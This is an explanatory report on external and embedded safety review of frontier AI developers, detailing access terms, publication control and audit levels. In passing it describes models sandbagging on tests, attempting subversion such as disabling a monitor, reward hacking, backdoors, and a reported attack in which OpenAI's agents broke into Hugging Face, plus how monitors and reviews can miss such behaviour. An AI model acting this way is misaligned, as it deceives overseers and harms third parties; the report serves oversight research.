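# Confidential Safety Review and External Oversight of Frontier AI Development

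## What confidential review and public oversight are

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, several have let outsiders test their models before release and, more recently, inspect their safeguards and investigate their accidents. Most of this work is confidential review, in which the developer may keep the evidence or the findings from the public. Reviewers usually sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal specified information without consent. In regulator-led oversight, a public body has the legal power to demand information or impose consequences.

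Confidential review and public oversight can differ in both confidentiality, which concerns who learns the result, and independence, which concerns who decides it. These properties are separate, since a regulator can work in secret and a company can publish a review that it controls from start to finish.

### What reviewers examine

Most reviews concern a model. The reviewer is usually a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside both the developer and the government, which gives the model questions or staged situations and studies how it responds. Some tests measure capability, such as skill at hacking or biology, while others check for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that evaluators may also examine the company, checking whether its safeguards work and whether its staff follow the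 safety rules it has announced. After a harmful or unauthorised event involving an AI system, there may be an incident investigation into what the system did and why.

Little of the evidence for any of this is public, and the version of a model that matters for safety is often not the one on sale. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving evaluators early checkpoints (versions of a model saved before its release) and "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, however harmful. Some evaluators could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This let them look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it detects a test. The final answers alone might not reveal this.

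Developers also use models inside the company, often before any public release, a practice called internal deployment. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the external testing of eight developers in 2025, relying largely on what the companies told it. It reported that outside testers of GPT-5 finished only after OpenAI had deployed the model broadly among its own staff. A review timed to the public launch would have come too late to address anything the model did during that earlier internal use.

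Evidence about a company's practices is in its monitoring systems, its training records and what its employees know. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks with software tools. The most important document in an incident is the transcript of the agent's actions, which only the developer holds. METR, a non-profit evaluator, proposes to investigate incidents by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An outsider needs the company's consent or a legal order to do any of this.

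### Who commands the review, and who may read it

Review arrangements differ in who is in charge of the review (the developer, an outside body or a regulator) and who may read the result (only the developer, a regulator or everyone).

Google DeepMind both commissioned the outside review of Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept the findings. The testers, whom Google did not name, chose their own methods. The Future of Life Institute found that the testers then gave Google their analyses and raw data, and that Google's experts rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. Google published its own account in a technical report.

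A developer can also control a review whose results are public. OpenAI publishes excerpts from evaluators' reports in its system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. It checks its summaries with the evaluator for accuracy but has the final say over what to include. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

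An evaluator generally has to wait until a model is released to conduct a review that an outside body controls and anyone can read. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may publish without its approval if they run their tests independently on the deployed model. However, these evaluators can work only with what any customer can see.

The European Union's AI Code of Practice comes closest to combining a review commissioned by the developer with reporting to a regulator. A developer that signs the code reports to the European Commission's AI Office. It must also engage qualified independent evaluators to assess its model for systemic risk, unless the model has already been proven comparably safe or reasonable efforts to find evaluators fail.

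A review can be both confidential and independent when a regulator compels the disclosures and reads them itself. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection and competition agency, has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, as Tom's Guide noted. It can compel documents and ordinarily keeps ongoing investigations non-public.

Not every government review is regulator-led in this sense. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review in which a public body tests certain frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The closest example of a state body whose findings can reach the public is in China. The developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had worked with an academy under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and that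 its evaluators may publish without approval once a model is released. This does not guarantee that they will publish.

Control over a review can be split between different parties. METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. The assessment covered the model's ability to speed up AI research but not its alignment (whether its behaviour follows the goals and constraints that people intended). Whether this is called Anthropic's review or METR's matters less than who chose the reviewer, set the scope, gave access to the systems, paid, and approved the final text.

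### The reasons for secrecy

One good reason to keep a review confidential, and the most familiar, is to protect trade secrets. Developers fear that evaluators working inside their companies could take proprietary methods to a rival, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Remedies under discussion in October 2026 included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. But a fact about how a company trained a model may be both commercially valuable and necessary for a reader to judge the risk. This conflict usually leads to redaction, the removal of information from a report before publication.

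Security is another reason for confidentiality. A detailed account of how a tester got past a safeguard helps others do the same, at least until the developer fixes the weakness. This justifies delaying publication more than it justifies permanent secrecy. Hazardous findings are different because no fix makes them safe to publish. When OpenAI had experts try their own biological scenarios from start to finish on a helpful-only model, they noted where it gave material, step-level help. A full transcript would give every reader that help.

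Evaluators also need confidentiality, because a test measures little once its questions have leaked into a model's training data. The EU Code therefore forbids signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' permission where doing so would undermine the evaluation.

Confidentiality also makes staff more candid, since an engineer who knows that a team skipped a check will speak more freely if the remark will not be published the next month. The drawback is that the reviewer may learn things it cannot use. A developer can make such information usable by issuing an attestation, a formal statement confirming something a reviewer learned informally, but the developer then decides which remarks to confirm.

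Contracts have kept more information confidential than these reasons justify. In the sample clauses that OpenAI published in November 2025, confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's work product and the terms of the agreement. Disclosing the terms seems to carry little risk, and OpenAI evidently thought so too, since it published the clauses. The narrowest remedy is to give reviewers the right to say publicly which requests the developer refused, what it redacted and how that affected their conclusions. Readers who know that evidence on a safeguard is missing can then give less weight to the conclusion about it.

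### Four yardsticks

Arrangements this various need common measures, and measures that an observer could actually take.

*Quality* is the share of real problems that a review finds and how rarely it raises false alarms. One can count the problems that reviewers reported and the developer confirmed, the problems that reviewers missed and that surfaced later, and the changes that followed. For example, OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise the method it had used to estimate the worst that a malicious person could achieve by retraining gpt-oss, its openly downloadable model. Their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it declined the rest. Readers can see the review's effect in those records, although OpenAI wrote them.

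*Trust* needs two measures, because people can trust a bad review. The first is whether customers, insurers or officials rely on a report without repeating the work. The second is whether that reliance is warranted, which depends on what the report discloses about methods, access and conflicts of interest, and on whether later events bear it out. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has written a standard of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, AEF-1, which includes questions on such points. NPR reported that METR has stated that its work with unreleased models and its subsidised access to AI products give it an incentive to keep relations with the companies "cordial", and that some of its staff have close personal ties to the companies' staff. A reader may justifiably trust METR less after learning this, or may trust it more because it disclosed the information.

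*Accountability* means that an identifiable person or body must answer for a finding and faces consequences for ignoring it. Its signs are a named recipient, a deadline, a documented fix, a withheld release, and a penalty. Publishing a finding may prompt these measures but does not put them in place by itself.

*Delay* covers both the days a model waits for its review and the days the public waits for the report. Neither should simply be as short as possible. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release. It cut the scope of its assessment to fit, then received only four days. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Compared with that minimum, the release schedule saved 16 business days but lowered the quality of the evaluation.

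### From testing under contract to the pledges of 2026

By 2025, some companies routinely had outsiders test their models under NDAs. OpenAI distinguished three forms of this testing: open-ended evaluations, in which outsiders apply their own methods; reviews of the company's methodology; and testing by subject experts, who try realistic tasks and score the model's help. It offered all its assessors payment that did not depend on the results, and it reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. METR, the security firm Irregular and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, all published work after going through this process. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of external testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

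In June 2026 Amodei called for much stronger oversight, with mandatory testing by qualified third parties for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wanted a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw a model, modeled on American aviation regulation, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. No such law passed that summer, but a series of incidents followed. The most serious was the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

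*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, proposed that every frontier developer permanently accept embedded assessment, a review by outsiders who work inside the developer's premises and systems for weeks or months. Anthropic committed to this immediately and unilaterally. It promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team that would verify safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that this access would equal that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also promised evaluators the right to release key findings "without editorial control". According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i test sui suoi LLM a valutatori esterni*, the pledge ruled out redacting a conclusion merely because it was unfavourable.

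Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes sit among a bank's employees. The comparison makes the proposal look somewhat better than it is, because bank supervisors answer to a public authority and are not chosen by the bank, whereas Anthropic would choose its own evaluators.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Some days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence" in what they publish. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic answered that this did not accurately describe all its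 discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew decided for themselves what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied wanting approval over full texts and said that it redacts confidential information but lets evaluators disclose whether there were major redactions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi judges that OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors fall short of Altman's pledge on access.

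The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came between the pledges and those agreements. Trump signed it on 29 September with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that the document is one page long and not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding".

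The signatories promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside check, and board oversight. For the outside check, each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls work as intended. The reports go to an independent committee of the company's board, which must ensure that the company fixes any problem. The four layers, as printed in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, include no promise of employee-like access and no duty to publish. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the Accord also does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method. On the two questions above, the developer both directs the review and receives its results, and the board committee is the only named party that must act on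 them.

In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic and that the Accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". Both arrangements let an outsider check the controls, but they differ on whether the outsider may publish. He also argued again for legislation, this time including embedded evaluators among its requirements.

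## The terms on which outside reviewers are let in

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company as embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit lab that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model). OpenAI published its protocols for the work, and Apollo and Transluce described their own terms, so outsiders can examine the terms in detail.

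Evaluators had already set out what they wanted. On 18 September, six days after Amodei and Altman made their pledges, the group behind AEF-1 published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 researchers had signed it by October. They asked for five things:

1. Evaluators should be independent of the developer and keep full editorial control.
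2. Each developer should admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and to speak to the company's board without a filter.
4. The developer should not be able to punish them for unwelcome findings, whether by lawsuit or by loss of funding.
5. Their access should match that of the company's own highly privileged employees, for the purposes of the evaluation.

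Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff were among the signatories, in a personal capacity. They had an interest in generous terms, but were also better placed than most to know which restrictions spoil an evaluation.

The letter cites AEF-1 as one example of how to turn such conditions into fixed terms. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions that a contract can fail to meet, for instance by allowing too few days, and its headings give evaluators a checklist for reporting the conditions they worked under. Transluce will use it this way in its final report on OpenAI. METR and SecureBio also adopted the standard early. No one enforces it, and the letter's signatories wrote that "far more work will be necessary" before embedded evaluators are effective.

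### Scope

The scope clause sets what the assessor may investigate. Apollo's is the most precise of the four. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models attempt subversion, which means covertly undermining the mechanisms that keep them or their successors aligned and under control. Apollo's job is to verify or refute four claims, which thezvi quotes from OpenAI's post: training gave the models no incentive to subvert; strong tests do not bring out subversion; models have not attempted it during internal use; and the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

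Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had recommended this design nearly seven weeks earlier. Its merit is that evidence can prove a definite claim wrong, and the developer cannot reply afterwards that the assessor answered a different question. The drawback is that nobody examines what the claims leave out. The claim about internal use also concerns everything the models have done inside the company, but Apollo may look only at agreed models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. One transcript of a model disabling a monitor would refute that claim, but Apollo could not confirm it for the models and months it cannot see, however many clean transcripts it read.

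METR will study OpenAI's largest training run so far using reinforcement learning, a method in which a model repeatedly tries tasks and receives a reward for success. It will set its own priorities within the run and look for misaligned behaviour, including behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. In October METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and it had also asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than the proposal. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled what it will cover.

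Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model collects the reward without doing the task as intended). According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the review will examine how good those tests are and what they fail to cover. This is an efficient use of six weeks, because a flaw in a test affects every model that OpenAI runs through it.

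Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will analyse the internals of models during training to help OpenAI monitor the runs, find faults and improve alignment. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi remarks that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a firm that helps debug a training run is poorly placed to judge that run afterwards.

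| Assessor | What it examines | Extent | What OpenAI opens to it | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Four claims about whether models subvert their controls | Six people, four months | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, training data and records, flagged behaviour, approved employees | Two reports: one on training incentives, one on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability |
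| METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large reinforcement-learning run | A first phase on that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is still under discussion | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from the run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests; past transcripts; safety documentation | One report, on released models only |
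| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Continuing work with embedded researchers | Internal models and systems, which it studies with its own platform | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds; OpenAI's researchers are the main readers |

Admitting four organisations with different skills largely provides the varied expertise sought in the letter. But their tasks hardly overlap, so if Transluce misjudges the alignment tests, no other assessor is assigned to catch the mistake.

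A larger gap is that none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi regards as the primary function of an embedded evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a 21 September paper by Jacob Charnock and colleagues at the research institute GovAI and elsewhere, recommended starting with three areas: model alignment, the monitoring of agents inside the company, and the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents. OpenAI's list is strong on alignment, touches on monitoring through Apollo's claim about detectability and the second METR assessment, and leaves out permissions. The paper also recommended continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, but two of OpenAI's pilots have fixed terms of six weeks and four months.

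### Access

OpenAI promises assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to its post as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible, though each assessor's access depends on what its own evaluation needs.

Apollo may see the relevant code and datasets, as well as the results of reinforcement-learning runs, including the model's written reasoning and the rewards it received. It may also send its own queries to checkpoints from the middle of training. An assessor who sees only the finished model might notice that it hides errors. Reading the reasoning alongside the rewards also lets the assessor tell whether the incentives in training taught the model to do this, for example if it received a high reward after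 reasoning that it should hide an error.

Transluce may read the raw chains of thought of the handful of models it reviews, along with a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. It may also see safety case documentation, the written argument that a system is safe enough to use, and run some of its own tests on the models. This is much more access than a pre-release tester usually gets.

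The rules for requesting more access limit what reviewers can see. Transluce can request further access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is welcome but hard to enforce, because a record showing a safety failure in a training method is unfavourable and quite possibly also a trade secret. If OpenAI withheld such a record, Apollo would have to accept the stated reason or dispute it without having seen the record.

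These terms give reviewers less access than a highly privileged employee has, and Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. On 29 September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, because the most severe risks may arise during internal deployment, long before release, and because many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted less access and called the result an ambitious first step. Neither Apollo nor Transluce can have thought these terms sufficient. They evidently judged that partial access was worth having, and a developer that knows this has little reason to offer more.

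### Staff, supervision and payment

OpenAI must review and approve each Transluce employee before the pilot begins, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. A company has good reason to check outsiders before showing them its unreleased models, but it could mistake a well-informed critic for a confidentiality risk. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. In contracts of this kind, a cool-off period is usually a wait before a person may take work that conflicts with their last job.

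Most of what is known about on-site supervision comes from an earlier exercise. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to probe the system it uses to monitor its agents. Both were escorted on the premises and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The November protocols again provide for a secure on-site environment, and OpenAI will supply Transluce with devices and temporary desks.

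Keeping the equipment in the building protects effectively against leaks and does little to hinder the review. An escort hinders it more, because staff may be less frank when a colleague from the security team is present. The letter's signatories wanted candid one-on-one conversations with staff for this reason. A company could get most of the security it needs by controlling the devices, without supervising the conversations.

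Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing, equipment and workspace. This is stricter than the letter, whose signatories object to payment that depends on the findings and to other significant business with the developer, but not to a fee itself. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a firm whose client recently considered buying it has more at stake in the relationship than a non-profit that takes no fee.

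Even an evaluator that refuses payment has an incentive to please OpenAI, because OpenAI can decline to invite it back. The pilot begins in early December and lasts six weeks. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second, longer assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised its details, so Transluce will probably be negotiating the next round at about the time it drafts its report on the pilot. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that without agreed standards, labs control the access evaluators depend on, and evaluators know it. The letter proposed to relieve this pressure through secure funding and protection against retaliatory lawsuits, but Transluce's published list of terms includes neither.

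### Conversations with employees and attestation

An embedded assessor's terms differ most from an employee's in the clause on conversations. Apollo may speak to employees on a list approved by OpenAI, and it may suggest names for that list. If someone who is not on the list approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to people who are not yet on the list.

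Requiring outside reviewers to involve OpenAI before they talk with its staff discourages the employees an investigator most wants to hear from. An engineer worried about a safeguard might mention it quietly to a reviewer down the corridor, but she is much less likely to do so if the reviewer must first report the approach to her employer. OpenAI can argue that it must know who is discussing unreleased models with whom, but that would justify a log of the conversations more easily than a requirement to involve the company beforehand.

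Anything an employee tells a reviewer falls under the rule on attestation. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week during a training run, for example, Apollo cannot publish the remark. It can look for proof in the monitoring records and, if it finds any, publish the finding as its own. Otherwise it can ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

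Requiring a document or a formal statement makes sense because employees misremember things and a published remark could expose the person who made it. The refusal clause also gives the arrangement some force, because readers of the final report would learn that Apollo had asked OpenAI to confirm something and that OpenAI had declined. But Apollo's ability to get independent proof depends on the access clause. If the monitor's records lie outside the agreed models and periods, Apollo has to rely on the attestation, and OpenAI then controls both ways of establishing the fact.

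The terms also differ between assessors. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem to really have permission to talk to employees. OpenAI's descriptions fit her count. The company says it offers Apollo and Transluce "researchers who can provide context" but mentions no such conversations for METR, and Goodfire mainly delivers results to OpenAI's researchers.

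### Who controls the report

Publication terms have changed quickly, mostly in the evaluators' favour. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR their most capable internal models and much non-public information. METR wrote each developer a private report, the developers approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. In the summer pilot on monitoring, OpenAI received 61 pages and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that OpenAI had redacted anything.

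Under the November terms, Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the text before release and may request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". That last phrase covers nearly everything an embedded assessor learns, because assessors are embedded to see what isn't public. The letter's signatories would restrict redaction to critical interests in intellectual property, security, public safety and the privacy of customers and individuals, and would put a time limit on the process. Transluce's summary of its terms doesn't mention a time limit. OpenAI's protocols do provide for responsible disclosure periods, which in security work give a company time to fix a weakness before anyone describes it publicly.

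Apollo's version is narrower on one point. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. A published report could therefore state that models attempted subversion during internal use but omit the transcripts that prove it, and readers would have to take the proof on trust. Publishing the finding alone is better than publishing neither, but it falls short of the public release of findings and evidence requested in the letter.

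A stricter rule applies to models that OpenAI uses only inside the company. Transluce may examine at least one of these but may not publish anything about it. If Transluce found that an internal-only model deceives its users in a way that OpenAI's tests miss, its public report could describe the weakness in the tests only if Transluce also showed it on a released model. OpenAI's reason is probably commercial, since published results would reveal an unreleased model's capabilities to rivals. However, Apollo will publish a report that covers internal deployment, so OpenAI evidently thinks that some conclusions about internal use are safe to publish. There seems to be no reason why Transluce could not publish such conclusions too, at least for results that reveal little about capability.

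The clauses on disclosing the limits of a review do the most to offset these restrictions. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its findings and a reader's ability to assess them, and it will list the questions it could not answer. On this point the November terms come close to the letter's demand for transparency about access, and they improve greatly on the summer pilot. OpenAI can still withhold a document, but it has to expect that the assessor will report the refusal.

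### Disputes

When Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access, redactions or other conditions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee receives the complete, unredacted findings in any case.

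This satisfies the letter's request for unfiltered communication with the board. The committee will also be able to compare the full findings with the published version and see exactly what was redacted, so it would know if the company's staff had cut something because it was embarrassing. This arrangement also resembles the route in the White House Accord, which OpenAI cites as one of its reasons for the programme.

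Disputes over redactions can be escalated only within OpenAI's own structure. If the committee sides with the executives, Transluce can only say publicly that restrictions affected its conclusions. Commercial contracts often send such disputes to an arbitrator whom neither party controls, and a similar clause would work well for redactions. The arbitrator would need to see only the disputed passage and the stated reason for removing it.

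### Anthropic, Faculty and the October talks

Anthropic promised more than OpenAI has granted, but by October it had published fewer details. In September it chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, while the two were still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. Amodei wrote in November that embedded evaluators had begun work.

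Unlike OpenAI's assessors, Faculty belongs to a large commercial group, Accenture. The letter's signatories say that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture advises companies on AI and helps them adopt it, so whether Faculty meets this condition depends on how much Accenture earns from work that involves Anthropic. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, said that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Faculty could earn that trust most simply by publishing its terms and Accenture's dealings with Anthropic.

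Publication was the hardest point in the talks. On 5 October, Reuters' sources described demands for strict editorial control, but these may not have lasted. One person said that by 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have moved past them. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The sources were anonymous and were describing ongoing negotiations, where parties often ask for more than they expect to get. The contract is firmer evidence of what was normal before the pledges, but it doesn't show what the companies signed after them.

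Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new firms, which is meant for the period in which they learn how its models work. Some caution is understandable, since a newcomer may misread what it sees, but a right to comment would address that. A right to approve goes much further and contradicts Amodei's September promise. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, the approval right would apply to its first embedded evaluator.

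OpenAI denied wanting approval over full texts, and this is consistent with its terms for Transluce, which writes its own report. The sources who described a company intent on control also had some basis, because OpenAI kept the power to limit the published evidence and, in Transluce's case, to block publication of all results on internal-only models. Both accounts can be accurate, since a company can leave an evaluator's conclusions alone and still limit the evidence made public.

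### Whether this is employee-like access

Critics said the November agreements fell well short of Altman's pledge of employee-like access. Von Arx pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message one another. She said to "imagine being an 'employee'" who may discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI dictates different terms to each assessor, with very different amounts of time and access.

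Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, responded that the assessors get deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question. The company told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns.

Ahmad's argument has some force. An assessor studying one training run does not need the sales forecasts, and even the letter's signatories ask for parity with employees only "for the purposes of their evaluations". But an outsider cannot request a document without knowing that it exists. Employees learn about an abandoned test, or a monitor that everyone distrusts, through conversations and message logs. Von Arx said that interviews show researchers their blind spots. When OpenAI selects the models, records and interviewees, the assessor can thoroughly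 test what OpenAI thought of but may never hear about the rest. Reading Slack would expose a good deal of irrelevant and private material, but searching only the relevant teams' channels would expose less of it.

The point about standards is true only in the narrow sense that no developer or regulator has made a standard for embedded work binding. But by November OpenAI had the Forum's letter, AEF-1, GovAI's paper and Apollo's principles to draw on, and several of its terms resemble them. It adopted their ideas on disclosure of limits and access to the board, but left out those on employee-level access and continuous assessment. Its assessors had asked for what it left out as well as what it adopted, so the choice probably reflects what OpenAI was willing to give more than any lack of guidance.

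The planned follow-up with Transluce will give an early indication of whether access deepens. OpenAI has said the follow-up should last about eight weeks and include more models, a closer look at the alignment tests, and information on how the results inform release decisions.

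## What inside access finds and what stays unchecked

Many of the facts that determine how dangerous a model is never appear in its answers to customers. Someone who asks a public chatbot for help with a cyberattack and gets a refusal learns that the safeguards held against that request, but not how skilled the model is without them or what agents running inside the company can do with it. To find that out, a reviewer needs access to the model without its safeguards, to its internals, or to the company's records and staff.

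### From the public product to the company's records

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides outside access into access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. It then describes three levels of access, each adding to the one below.

At Access Level 1, evaluators have black-box access before release, so they can send the model questions and read its answers but cannot look inside it. They also get earlier checkpoints, the helpful-only version and the chain of thought. They can switch off the classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers. This lets them tell whether the model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the skill or because a filter stopped it. The main weakness of black-box testing is that evaluators can try only a tiny share of what users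 might type, so the result depends heavily on their skill at prompting. Black-box testing is also unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Access Level 2 adds grey-box access, a limited view of the model's workings. Evaluators can see the probability that the model assigned to each word it might have written. This lets them directly measure the risk of a dangerous one-word answer that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts, which they would probably miss by reading a few hundred answers. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. This can bring back abilities that safety training suppressed, so evaluators can better estimate the worst that a malicious user could get from the model.

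Access Level 3 adds white-box access, which lets evaluators see all of the model's activations, the numbers it computes between the question and the answer. Evaluators can search these for signs that the model is lying or deliberately underperforming, and can alter them to see how the answer changes. No outside evaluator had tried this on a closed model when Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026. Goodfire's work at OpenAI has since come closer to this.

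The developer also shares more information at each higher level of access. At the lowest level, it lists its safety measures and briefly describes its own test results. At the highest, the evaluator reads the full internal reports and transcripts and a detailed breakdown of the training data. A low score in a developer's test may mean that the model is harmless or that the developer tested it badly, and an evaluator usually needs the transcripts to tell which.

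Reading and testing at this depth takes time. The EU Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have but have little time to design new ones, so a developer gives up very little by offering deep access on such a schedule.

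These levels describe access to a single model, and a thorough test of one model can still mislead readers about the company that made it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this an abstraction error in *Frontier AI Auditing*. A reviewer may test the best-behaved product and miss an internal model with wider permissions. The company may relax a filter or connect a new tool after the test, so the result no longer applies. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, for example when an agent splits a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. A thief may be able to copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from a poorly protected server, even if the public interface is secure. To rule out these errors, reviewers need logs of computing use, records of release decisions and past incidents, and staff who can tell them whether anyone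 follows the written procedure.

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which state how much confidence an audit can give.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors see | What they can detect | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Versions of one system, some documents, a few key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
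| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training logs, safety cases, staff from several departments | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
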